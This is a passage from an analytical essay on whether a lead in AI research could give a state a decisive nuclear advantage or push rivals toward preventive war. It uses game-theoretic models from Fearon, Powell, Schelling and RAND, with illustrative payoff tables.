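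The third way, missile defence, has to work against everything that gets through. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that the present American system has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. If the United States fired four at each incoming warhead, it would miss about 4 per cent of the warheads and run out of interceptors after the eleventh. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. Even a perfect missile defence would leave other routes open. Fearon suggests that a threatened state might smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's territory, as traffickers do with drugs.

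A first strike also has to succeed against every target at once. In a hypothetical example, the rival has 5 submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers on the road, and the attacker has the same chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 5 submarines | Chance of destroying all 100 launchers | Chance of destroying everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
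| 99% | 95% | 37% | 35% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% | 90% |

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each target would still miss at least one more often than not. But the table assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently, which may be wrong for a scientific breakthrough. A new kind of sensor might well find every submarine or none. If the whole system had a 95 per cent chance of working, the attacker would have a 95 per cent chance of destroying every target.

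Fearon's best argument also applies to that case. A state can test a sensor or a missile, but it cannot rehearse thousands of steps against a real enemy who is trying to deceive it. So the leading state might have a system that would work and still not know whether to trust it. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept an AI system's assurance that it had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 per cent certainty.

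### A surprise attack in peacetime

Fearon's conclusion applies to states whose forces are "well-postured", meaning spread out, hidden and ready to survive an attack. Pimpale argues that in peacetime most forces are not. Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, where they are fixed targets. Most submarines are in port, and bombers are on airfields. If an attacker struck without warning, the only weapons it would have to find are the few submarines at sea, and it would have to destroy everything else before the victim could respond.

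Pimpale thinks a disarming first strike is possible because missiles fired from submarines near the victim's coast could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while the victim's leaders would need 15 minutes or more to assess the attack and order a reply. Cyberattacks and strikes on those leaders might delay a reply further. The attacker would then need a defence against any missiles that survived. Pimpale suggests thousands of cheap ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 more in orbit, which he thinks a superpower could afford if AI cut the cost of each by orders of magnitude.

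The plan relies on the victim suspecting nothing. If the victim sent its launchers onto the roads and more submarines to sea, which requires no new inventions, the attacker's task would become much harder. Pimpale accepts that a higher alert level helps the defender. But launchers on the road and forces ready to fire at the first warning make accidents more likely. Fearon also admits that some of his own countermeasures are risky. For example, a state could program its missiles before launch so that nobody could interfere with them afterwards, but he calls this dangerous.

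Fearon seems more convincing when a rival has had enough warning to prepare, and Pimpale when it has not. A state building 100,000 orbital interceptors would have trouble keeping them secret, though Pimpale suggests that it might disguise an orbital weapon as something harmless, such as a data centre in space.

### Between knowing how and having built

A better model can go into use as soon as a laboratory has trained it, but a weapon has to go through design, testing, production and operator training. AI research mainly speeds up the design. Suppose a sensor network takes 4 years to design, 3 to test and 5 to build, or 12 years in all. If AI makes design ten times faster, the programme still takes 8.4 years. If AI also halves the testing time, it takes 6.9. To get below 5 years, the state would also have to cut the building time by more than a third.

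Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough AI lead could break out of mutual deterrence in two to five years. He sets his scenario in the mid-2030s, with AI that can do most programming and office work, and assumes that it also takes over much of the engineering and production preparation. He is less sure of some of this because today's systems reason poorly about physical objects. He also says that even an infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments.

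Military organisations add further delay. Fearon describes the thousands of small decisions needed to turn a brilliant idea for drone swarms into a force that can use them, and the conflicts of interest inside the organisations that have to make those decisions. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces will depend less on the technology than on how well they absorb it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's work on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests a state is unlikely to turn an AI lead into military dominance quickly.

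Aschenbrenner expects AI to shorten the production stage too. He imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. If that happened, the leader's industry would matter more than its algorithms. Fearon partly agrees. He thinks AI's greatest military effect may come from making a country's defence industry far more efficient than anyone else's. But someone would have to build the robot factories first, and robotics has been improving more slowly than software.

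Software weapons avoid most of this delay. A leader could use a new method of breaking into military networks almost as soon as its AI found one, but Fearon expects the effects of such attacks to be temporary. The weapons that might disarm a rival permanently, such as sensors across an ocean or interceptors in orbit, need the most construction. The leader would therefore probably have a period in which it could disrupt its rival's forces but not eliminate them.

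The rival needs time as well, because a new class of submarines takes as long to build for defence as for attack. But many countermeasures are simpler than the weapons they defeat. Decoys, tunnels and new patrol routes don't require a lead in AI, and Pimpale accepts that a defender could build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. He argues, however, that the leader, with better research, would work out how to defeat each countermeasure faster than the rival could produce new ones. That may be true of design, but it's less clearly true of physical construction.

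### How much retaliation a leader would accept

The fourth premise concerns how much retaliatory damage a government would accept. Winter-Levy says that a single surviving submarine would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory. Pimpale thinks this varies, and that a government already at war or not answerable to voters might accept losing a city or two. He reports that a secret American study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, a new missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. He says the United States could also track almost all Soviet missile submarines at the time, yet it did not attack.

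Fearon doubts that many states in the lead would ever see enough to gain. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one. The leader could win every such auction only if its rival had almost nothing left to bid with.

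The leader might not need to strike. Pimpale describes a state that openly builds the means to disarm its rival and then waits for it to give in. That would spare the leader the risks of a war, but a rival that could see the preparations would have time to work on countermeasures. The rival might also doubt that the leader would attack. The threat is much weaker if the rival can still expect to destroy even one or two cities in retaliation.

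### Keeping the lead

A decisive strategic advantage has to last, and rivals can shorten an AI lead by stealing the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a scale of five security levels, the highest of which would protect a laboratory against a top-priority operation by a powerful state. They put AI companies at level two or three and think that reaching four or five would take much longer than a few months. A rival may not need to break in, because it can train its own model on the answers that a better model gives to paying users. This method is known as distillation, and American companies have already accused competitors of using it.

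The longer the leader takes to turn research into weapons, the more time rivals have to steal its work. If a breakout takes two to five years, the laboratory has to protect its best model throughout. A rival that stole the model at the start would gain much of the research lead, provided it had the chips and engineers to use it. If the theft came at the end, the rival would get the designs but not the factories or satellites, so the leader's advantage would rest on what it had built, which would take time to copy.

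Pimpale suspects that leading laboratories have similar capabilities today largely because researchers change jobs and take secrets with them. If governments treated these secrets as a matter of national security, leaks might become rarer and leads longer. It seems plausible that this would reduce theft and gossip, but it would not stop a rival from making the same discovery itself. Pruet and colleagues give the example of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange coded messages without first sharing a key. British intelligence discovered it and kept it secret for years before researchers elsewhere discovered it independently and published it. A capable AI system could make such rediscoveries more common, so a weapon that relied on a single insight in physics might not stay exclusive for long.

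Hendrycks and colleagues think the first state to fully automate AI research might keep its advantage for years, or even indefinitely. Keeping it would be easiest if the state used it early, for example to shut down every other AI programme by force or threat. But to shut down a nuclear-armed state's programme, it would first have to overcome that state's deterrent.

### Real and imagined advantages

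Fearon seems right that a research lead alone would not give a state control over a nuclear rival with well-protected forces. The exception would be a lead so large, and production so fast, that the rival had no time to protect its forces. Lalwani also says a very fast take-off could change the calculation. These are judgments about technology that does not exist yet, and a frightened government may reach different ones.

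Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, argues in the same collection as Fearon that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for deterrence than how fast it actually advances.

A state also needs more confidence to launch a disarming strike than to fear one. In the example with 5 submarines and 100 launchers, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each target had a 35 per cent chance of destroying them all. Few leaders would start a nuclear war on those odds. But a government that believed its rival had a 35 per cent chance of disarming it completely would have good reason to be alarmed, and it might believe this when the true figure was close to zero. A state that is behind could therefore attack because it believes the leader is about to gain a decisive advantage, even if no state can achieve one.

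## What kind of window a research lead opens

A government that wrongly believes its rival will soon be able to disarm it is more likely to attack if it also believes it has little time to act. Several writers now describe a lead in AI research much as Cold War strategists described exposed missiles. But in a contest over research, the leading state, the trailing state or both can be short of time, and they might rush to do anything from bombing a data centre to releasing an untested model.

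### Three windows

Use-it-or-lose-it pressure, in the strict sense, falls only on the owner of something exposed, such as a force of bombers on an open airfield.

A state faces a closing window when its chance to stop a rival is running out. It may have nothing of its own at risk yet. It could sabotage the leader's data centres this year, but it expects the leader to be better defended or too strong to attack by next year. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* describes how this could lead to war. A state far enough ahead could take control of the world without fear of retaliation, and a state that was behind might foresee this and decide it had no better option than to start a war first.

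A race window opens when each side thinks the first to deploy a powerful system will win, so both deploy early. The main danger is that the system does not work as intended, which can happen without either side attacking the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the countries most willing to take shortcuts on safety could get ahead.

People often treat these windows as one. An article from Australia's Lowy Institute uses "preemption" for launching an unfinished and unsafe AI system so that the rival cannot deploy one first, which is not what strategists mean by the word. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of devices on AI chips that would let states check each other's promises, Aarne and Petrie (2025) write that the feedback loop could push states either to stop a rival from starting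 one or to take risks rushing to start their own. Both pressures could exist at once, but they need different remedies. Better safety testing would make a race less dangerous, but it would not reassure a state that feared what the leader's AI could do when it worked perfectly. Stronger defences around a data centre would reassure its owner and leave the trailing state less time to attack it.

The Lowy article also claims that states will rationally race even when the risk of catastrophe is high. An example with invented numbers suggests that this depends on what each state expects the other to do. A state can deploy now, with a 50 per cent risk of a catastrophe that ruins both sides, or test for six months and cut the risk to 2 per cent. Whoever deploys first wins. Winning is worth 10, coming second 2 and catastrophe 0.

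Deploying now is worth 5 on average. Testing is worth 9.8 if the rival also holds back, and 1 if the rival rushes out its own untested system. The state should rush only if it thinks the rival is more than 55 per cent likely to do so. If leaders rated defeat at −10, worse than the catastrophe, the threshold would fall to about a third. With the original values but only a 10 per cent risk from rushing, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, so a race is hardest to avoid when the risk looks modest.

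*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the same choice more fully. In its model, whether racing is a state's best response to its rival depends on the capability gap between them and on how bad a catastrophe would be. The paper gives a catastrophe a probability of 15 per cent. It identifies four strategic situations and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

### Comparing missiles with a research loop

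| | First-strike missiles | A research loop |
|---|---|---|
| What an attacker can destroy | Most of the force, if it is in silos | Chips and data centres, but not copies of the model kept elsewhere |
| What waiting costs | The owner may lose its missiles in one attack | The trailing state may fall further behind, and the leader may lose its lead to theft |
| Warning time | Minutes | Probably months or years, but with no clear signal at the start |
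| Whether it can attack by itself | Yes | No, though its models might help to break into networks |
| Whether its effect is reversible | No | Partly, since a rival can catch up, but nobody can unlearn a discovery |

Data centres create the same basic temptation as missiles. Both are valuable and exposed, so the owner may want to use them, and the enemy to destroy them, while there is still time.

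The comparison with missile silos fails most clearly on what an attack would achieve. In the silo example, a strike with ten-warhead missiles cut the victim's force from 100 missiles to an average of four, which limited the retaliation. An attacker that destroyed every one of the leader's data centres would provoke retaliation and still face all 100 missiles. A trailing state could hope that a limited attack, perhaps by sabotage, would not lead to nuclear war, but it would have to rely on the leader's restraint just when the leader had most reason to be angry.

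A rival's research lead also gives a government far more time than a missile warning would to check its information, consult allies or negotiate, but the government may never get a clear alarm. The Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, points out that aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive evidence of the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, and that nothing similar is likely to reveal the start of an automated AI research loop.

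A research loop is more like a weapons laboratory than a weapon, because the threat it poses depends on what it produces. But fear of what it might produce could affect decisions long before anyone had built a weapon. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* describes this case too. If a new technology would let its owner destroy a rival's retaliatory forces, states would have a clear reason to start a war once it existed, and some might have a reason to start one sooner.

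### The leader is also in a hurry

Most accounts of this danger concentrate on the trailing state. In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, RAND's Burdette and Demelash ask more broadly whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of advanced AI for themselves, as well as to deny them to rivals. A leading state might go to war if it expected to lose its advantage.

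The leader could lose its advantage in several ways. An attack on its data centres would destroy chips that could take years to replace. Rendall and colleagues note that a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, so a war there could also cut off the replacements. If a rival stole the leader's model, the leader would keep its capability but no longer be the only one to have it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that less ambitious operations than stealing the model could erase a substantial part of the lead. For example, stealing a description of a new training method might be enough.

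The leader may also have little time even if nobody attacks it or steals from it. In the earlier example of a tenfold speed-up, the leader kept its two-year lead for only four months before its rival sped up too. If Pimpale is right that escaping mutual deterrence would take two to five years, four months would be far too short to build missile defences or a network of undersea sensors. The leader could still break into its rival's networks, demand concessions, or sabotage the rival's data centres to stop its speed-up from starting. Sabotage would probably do the most to preserve the lead, but it would look to the rival like the start of a war.

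*AI takeoff and nuclear war* gives two further reasons why a leader might attack. If new technology favoured attack over defence, even a state that was clearly ahead might strike a rival to stop it from developing something dangerous. And a state with a secret advantage might be unable to use it on a small scale without letting its adversaries learn and respond. For example, if a state had a new way of breaking into military networks, the victim would start repairing the weakness as soon as it discovered the first break-in. The state would be tempted to save the method for one large attack, and to launch it before the victim found the weakness.

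Unlike the owner of exposed missiles, however, the leader also gains by waiting, because its research continues. Suppose that exploiting the lead now is worth 5 to it. In a year, it would be worth 9 if the lead survived and 1 if it did not. Waiting is the better choice unless the leader thinks it has a more than even chance of losing its lead within the year. A government would probably wait if it trusted its laboratories' security, but might not if it had just found a spy in its best laboratory.

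According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI) from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the United States probably lacks the security to stop China from tracking technical developments inside American projects. Tracking a project is easier than stealing its model, but a rival that could track a project might soon be able to steal the model too.

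### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

If both states have reasons to hurry, each must also consider the other's reasons. Schelling analysed this problem in 1958 with the story of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

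In a version with simple numbers, each state gets 10 if both wait, 6 if it strikes alone, 2 if both strike and 0 if it waits while the rival strikes. Both like peace best. If p is the probability that a state gives to its rival striking, then:

value of waiting = 10 × (1 − p)

value of striking = 6 × (1 − p) + 2 × p

Striking gains a state 2 if the rival was going to strike and loses it 4 if the rival was not. Striking is therefore better when 2p is greater than 4 × (1 − p), which means when p, the chance that the rival strikes, is above 2/3. If the payoff for striking alone rises to 9, a mistaken strike loses only 1, and the threshold falls to 1/3. A state that sees a 40 per cent chance of attack should wait in the original case, where waiting is worth 6 and striking 4.4, but should attack with the higher payoff, which makes striking worth 6.2. Both states still prefer peace to any attack.

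| Payoff for striking alone | What might produce it | Striking pays if the chance of a rival strike is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Destroying data centres but no nuclear weapons | 82% |
| 6 | Destroying much of the rival's nuclear force | 67% |
| 9 | Destroying nearly all of it | 33% |
| 10 | Destroying all of it at no cost | 0% |

A trailing state that can only hit data centres is on the top row, so it would need to be almost sure it was about to be attacked before it struck in self-defence. Research that produced counterforce weapons would move the leader down the table. If the leader's payoff for striking alone rose above 10, it would do better to strike whether or not its rival did. The trailing state, knowing this, would strike too, since it would get 2 rather than 0. Both would then get 2, although each could have had 10 if neither had struck.

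For this reason, Schelling thought a state might benefit from limiting its own ability to surprise its enemy, or even from paying to improve the enemy's warning system. He compared this to two partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business.

Schelling also found that calculation alone would not make suspicion feed on itself. If each state has a 20 per cent chance of attacking through madness or accident, and both know this, neither has a reason to strike first, because the chance is below 2/3. Neither therefore has more to fear than the original 20 per cent. If one state's chance were 70 per cent, that alone would lead the other to strike, and both would end up attacking.

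Suspicion does grow by stages if nervousness or an unreliable warning system affects the decision. A radar operator can mistake a seagull for a bomber or miss a real bomber. A government that becomes more afraid will tell its operators to miss fewer bombers, which means more false alarms and a greater chance of attacking by mistake. Its rival sees the greater danger and does the same. Evidence about AI research would be much harder to interpret than a radar screen. A sudden rise in a laboratory's electricity use, for example, could mean an automated research loop or just a new product. But the decisions would also be slower, which would give each side more time to correct its mistakes.

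The Modern War Institute suggests that chronic doubt about the nuclear balance might drive states to build more weapons and spy more aggressively, but might also weaken the incentive to strike first. In the payoff example, a state that was unsure its strike would work might value striking alone at 6 instead of 9, and the threshold would return to 2/3.

Striking first also loses its appeal if a state can survive being struck. If the payoff for being struck while waiting rises from 0 to 2, a state gains nothing by attacking first, even if it is certain that an attack is coming. Submarines at sea help nuclear forces survive a first strike in this way. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States take a similar approach to AI by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's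 AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A leader that expected to recover from sabotage would be under less pressure to exploit its lead early.

This would do less for a trailing state that feared decline more than attack, because such a state would value peace at less than 10. If it valued peace at 7 and the payoff for striking alone were still 6, the threshold for striking would again be 1/3. If it valued peace at less than 6, it would prefer to attack even a rival it was sure would never strike. This is prevention, and it stems from the commitment problem, which is that a rising state cannot bind itself today not to exploit its greater power tomorrow.

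### Four hard cases

If the leading state moved its research inside a mountain that no bomb, hacker or spy could reach, it would no longer have to fear attack or theft, so it could be patient. But the trailing state would lose its best chance to stop the research, so it would have the most reason to attack while the site was still being built. After that, it could attack only what lay outside, such as the power stations and the supply of new chips, or threaten the whole country. A hidden laboratory would not reassure a rival the way a hidden submarine does, because the laboratory might be developing a way to find the rival's submarines.

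A leader could also limit its loop to medicines, materials and commercial software. If the rival could verify this, it would have no new weapon to fear for now. But Aarne and Petrie see two problems. Some dangerous military uses of AI may not need an easily identifiable facility. And by the time an unforeseen weapon became possible, the trailing state might be so far behind in technology and wealth that it had little left to bargain with. They think it might therefore prefer to use its military and economic leverage early.

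That seems a better reason for early bargaining than for early war. The trailing state's nuclear weapons would still deter an invasion, however much richer the leader became. The danger would be greater if the leader could switch its civilian chips and models to weapons research within a few weeks, because its rival would then have to treat them as military capacity.

If two states start their loops together, neither has a rival's lead to fear, and Katzke and Futerman rightly stress in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that advantage is relative. But small differences could grow. On the accelerating curve described earlier, a state that started one month late would be only about 10 per cent behind at first, but by month 18 it would have about half the leader's level. Both sides would know this, so a race window could be most tempting when they were nearly equal.

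Equal progress could also be dangerous if both states learned to find each other's submarines at the same time. Each would then value striking alone at about 9 and know that the other did too, much as two states with ten-warhead missiles would. But Chan and colleagues note that gains in fields that favour defence could improve stability. AI might therefore make two equal states safer or less safe, depending on whether it improved hiding submarines faster than finding them.

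Finally, the loop might stall. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) disputes that take-off would be rapid where progress depends on physical inventions and experiments. A rival probably could not tell in the early months whether a loop would stall, so it might feel the same pressure to attack as it would in a real explosion. But if it waited and the loop did stall, it would have a chance to catch up without a war. A stall would also change the strategic situation, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that a leader's adversaries may need to trust its promises only until such a change.

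The leader would probably notice the slowdown in its own results before anyone outside did, and it would know that its lead was about to start shrinking. This would give it a stronger reason to exploit that lead quickly, even though its rival had less to fear from waiting.

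## Why a trailing state might attack rather than wait

A trailing state that expects to fall further behind could try to make a deal, accepting a smaller say in world affairs in return for its safety. Both states would then avoid a damaging war. To explain why the trailing state might attack instead, one has to show that no deal would satisfy it or that none would last. Political scientists worked on this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Many of them start from a 1995 article by James Fearon, who also doubts that AI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power.

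### Why there is usually a deal to be had

Suppose, as Fearon does in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, that two states are dividing $100 and that a war to win all of it would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning, war is worth 50 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. If one state becomes so strong that it would win nine times in ten, war is worth $70 to it and −$10 to the other. The splits that both would accept now favour the stronger state, but there are still many of them. Weakness alone therefore doesn't explain why a state would fight, because a poor deal can still be better than a war.

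Fearon finds two ways in which sensible governments can miss such a deal. In one, each government knows things about its own forces or resolve that the other doesn't, and each has a reason to bluff. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at 50 per cent if it attacked immediately. Japan could not easily correct the Russians' mistake, because they would not have believed an announcement alone and a proper explanation might have given away the plan of attack. A state with a secret breakthrough in AI would have the same difficulty proving its strength to a rival.

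The other explanation for war is the commitment problem, in which both governments can see a deal they would prefer to war but cannot trust each other to keep it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both explanations to the run-up to superintelligence and argues that the risk of war is significant and that the commitment problem is the larger cause.

Better information does not always prevent war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) points out that in the standard models of bluffing, a state that knew exactly what its rival wanted would always rather concede it than fight. But after Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, Britain became more certain of his aims and more certain that it would not satisfy them.

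Powell also rejects the idea that states fight because they cannot divide what they are fighting over. Someone might apply this idea to a decisive advantage in AI, which by definition only one state can hold. Powell argues that two states could settle even an indivisible prize by drawing lots. If one would win a war with a probability of 0.6, a lottery could give it the prize with the same probability, and both would avoid the losses of war. But the loser would have to accept the result, and nobody can hold two nuclear powers to it the way binding arbitration holds two companies.

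### A shift too fast to buy off

In Powell's explanation of preventive war, a state that is weak now but expects to be strong later has to offer its rival enough to prevent an attack while the rival still has a good chance of winning. It can concede part of this at once but has to promise the rest, and the rival can foresee that the state may have no reason to keep its promise once it is strong.

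In a simple version with invented numbers, two states dispute a prize that yields 1 unit in every period. Each values a unit received next period at 0.9 of a unit received now, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. The winner of a war takes all of it. The trailing state has a 0.5 chance of winning today, but once the leader's research succeeds, its chance will drop to 0.1 and stay there.

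If the trailing state attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 = 5, minus what the war costs it. If it waits, the most the leader can hand over today is the whole of the current period, which is 1. From then on, a leader that drove a hard bargain would offer only what the trailing state could get by fighting, which is 0.1 × 10 = 1 minus the cost of war. If war costs the trailing state more than 1, that is nothing at all. Waiting is then worth 1, and the trailing state attacks whenever war would cost it less than 4. (If war costs it less than 1, waiting is worth at most 1.9 and attacking at least 4, so it attacks in that case too.)

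If the trailing state's chance of winning falls only to 0.45, it can still fight, so the leader has to keep making concessions to keep the peace. The middle columns of the table use a war cost of 2 for the trailing state, and the last column gives the cost below which it would attack.

| Chance of winning from the next period on | Value of waiting | Value of attacking now | Attacks if war costs it less than |
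|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4 |
| 0.40 | 2.80 | 3.00 | 4 |
| 0.42 | 2.98 | 3.00 | 2.2 |
| 0.45 | 3.25 | 3.00 | never attacks |

Both governments know every number in this example, and neither is reckless or mistaken. War still breaks out in the top row, even though it destroys value they could have shared, because the leader cannot make next year's concessions this year.

The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose that the trailing state's chance falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in eight steps of 0.05, one in each period. It ends up as weak as in the top row, but it never attacks, because at every step the leader can concede enough to keep the peace for one more period. The concessions can be large. If war would do damage of 2 to the trailing state, the leader has to give up three-quarters of the first period's prize.

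With automated research, the danger of an attack therefore depends on how far the balance of power could shift before the two states could strike a new bargain. If the leader needed several years to build sensors and interceptors, its rival would lose ground gradually, and the two could adjust their terms as they went. If the rival's position collapsed suddenly, perhaps because AI had found a way into its command network, they would have no time to adjust.

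The figure of 4 assumes that the leader will later take everything it can. But Powell argues that a leader could credibly promise to give up as much as it could not win by fighting. A leader with a 0.9 chance of victory could win 9 of the 10, so it can promise 1 from the next period on, which is worth 0.9 today. Waiting is then worth up to 1.9, and the trailing state attacks only if war costs it less than 3.1. If war would also cost the leader 2, the leader could promise 3, and the trailing state would attack only if war cost it less than 1.3. On those terms, a fall in the trailing state's chance of victory to 0.4 would never lead to war. A leader could therefore do much to prevent an attack over a moderate shift by being generous, if its rival believed that it would be.

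In Powell's own version, war destroys a share d of the prize, and D is the amount by which the rising state's chance of winning increases. If both states care almost as much about the future as about the present, the declining state fights when:

D × (1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the trailing state gains from attacking only if the leader's chance of winning would otherwise rise by more than 0.25. If war would destroy half, the rise would have to be more than 1, which is impossible. Taken literally, this rules out a preventive war that would ruin both countries. But a government might think it could attack without starting such a war, or it might consider the coming loss as bad as ruin.

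A preventive war also has to remove the threat that prompted it. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue in *The Armed Peace* that the usual account is incomplete because it does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. The simple example assumes that fighting solves it, because the winner takes everything permanently. An air raid on a data centre would settle far less. If the leader rebuilt within a year, the trailing state would face the same prospect again, and the leader would now be an enemy.

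Powell describes another route to war, which doesn't require a shift in the balance of power. A state may find it cheaper to try to remove a threat than to deter it forever. In the example's units, a trailing state that had to spend 0.3 in each period on chips and defences to keep up would pay 3 in all, so it might prefer a war that cost less than 3 and ended the competition. Between two nuclear powers, though, it's hard to see how a war could end the competition at so low a cost.

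### When attacking beats waiting

Models in which the winner takes everything fit wars of conquest better than they fit an attack on a nuclear power's laboratories. The trailing state would not expect to conquer the leader. It would be trying to stop one thing from happening, without knowing whether it would happen or whether an attack would stop it. Four quantities describe its choice:

- b is the chance, as the trailing state sees it, that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and use it.
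- L is what the trailing state would lose in that case.
- s is the chance that an attack prevents it.
- C is the expected cost of attacking, including retaliation.

If the trailing state waits, it expects to lose b × L. If it attacks, it pays C and still expects to lose (1 − s) × b × L, because the attack may fail. Attacking is therefore better when:

s × b × L > C

If L is 100, s is 0.5 and C is 30, the trailing state should attack only if it thinks b is above 0.6. If s is 0.2, the left side cannot exceed 20, so even certainty that the leader is about to dominate would not justify an attack. A government could therefore be terrified and still decide not to attack because it saw no useful target.

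Here b is the chance that remains after the trailing state has done everything else it could in peacetime. If it could cut b from 0.8 to 0.4 by stealing the leader's model, it would have no reason to fight in this example. Hiding its submarines better or building more mobile missiles might also reduce b.

Sabotage short of war harms the attacker less than an open strike does, but it is also less likely to work. The figures here are illustrative, and L is still 100.

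| Action | s | C | Belief b needed to beat waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 0.1 | 2 | above 0.2 |
| Limited strike on concentrated data centres | 0.5 | 30 | above 0.6 |
| Limited strike on dispersed data centres | 0.2 | 30 | none is enough |
| General war | 0.8 | 90 | none is enough |

A state that believed b was 0.4 would sabotage but not bomb. If the leader's data centres were concentrated, bombing would become the better choice once b rose above 0.7, because its greater chance of success would then outweigh its higher C. Without the option of sabotage, the state would have bombed at b = 0.6. So the option of sabotage makes open war somewhat less likely in this calculation, as long as the sabotage does not itself start one. If sabotage had a one in ten chance of starting a conflict with a C of 80, its own C would rise from 2 to 10, and no value of b would justify it.

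The rule compares attacking now with never attacking, but a government can also wait a year. Suppose that b is 0.7, s is 0.5, and the government will learn for certain within the year whether the danger is real. Attacking now gains 0.5 × 0.7 × 100 − 30 = 5. If the government waits, it will attack only if the danger proves real. If s falls to 0.4 in that time because the leader has improved its defences, waiting gains 0.7 × (40 − 30) = 7 on average, so the government should wait. If s would fall to 0.35, waiting gains only 3.5, and the government should attack at once.

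Uncertainty could therefore encourage a trailing state either to attack or to wait. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* ("Geopolitical risks in a race towards artificial general intelligence") says that uncertainty about advanced AI might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or close the danger is. In the calculation, uncertainty favours waiting if the government expects to learn something useful while it can still act.

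### RAND's framework

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) presents RAND's framework for this decision, which has four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, the effectiveness of each preventive strategy, the cost of each, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Anthropic's Jack Clark quotes this list in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025).

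The expected shift affects both b and L. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders believe that artificial general intelligence will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state to keep its lead. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, the risk falls, because governments may feel that they still have time to catch up. A slow shift also lowers the risk in the eight-step example, but there the reason is that it leaves time for a deal.

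In the table, s is the effectiveness of a strike, which might target the leader's data centres, the power plants that supply them or the supply chains behind both. The RAND work suggests that, if progress depends on ever larger computing facilities, states should spread them out, harden them and build spares, so that research does not rely on a few vulnerable sites. These measures could remove the case for a strike altogether, as cutting s from 0.5 to 0.2 did in the table. They would matter less if progress came to depend more on ideas than on very large facilities, because an attacker would then have little to bomb.

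Clark presents resilience mainly as a way of raising C, the cost of an attack. An attacker that has to hit thirty sites instead of three must use more force over a wider area, some of it probably near cities. The victim would find such an attack harder to treat as a limited incident.

The inevitability of conflict matters because a state that expects a war anyway gives less weight to the cost of starting one. Burdette and Demelash count excessive demands from a stronger rival as conflict, as well as fighting. Suppose the trailing state sees an even chance of an equally costly war later, which attacking now would prevent. The extra cost of attacking then falls from 30 to 15, and the belief needed to justify an attack falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Two governments on tolerably good terms could face the same technology and the same odds without either attacking.

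They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They base this judgement on three scenarios, since no state has yet faced the choice. They also conclude that a state trying to preserve a monopoly on artificial general intelligence is relatively more likely to start a preventive war than one trying to prevent a monopoly. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, says the same of preventive attacks in general.

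Under the rule, they could be right for several reasons. Before anyone has the technology, the trailing state has to guess what the technology can do, and it has to attack a rival whose forces are probably at least as good as its own. A state that already has the technology knows from its own system what a second one could do, and may have better defences and better ways to sabotage a rival's programme. Suppose that these advantages cut its C to 10, and that it would lose only 40 if its monopoly ended. With s at 0.5, it attacks if it thinks its monopoly is more than 50 per cent likely to end. This threshold is lower than the trailing state's 60 per cent, although the state with the monopoly has less than half as much to lose.

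Clark notes that if war becomes likelier when leaders believe in very powerful AI, government advisers who explain how powerful it might become could add to the danger. But this seems a poor reason for them to stay silent, because leaders who know nothing about AI cannot disperse their data centres or negotiate over them.

### If the lead really were decisive

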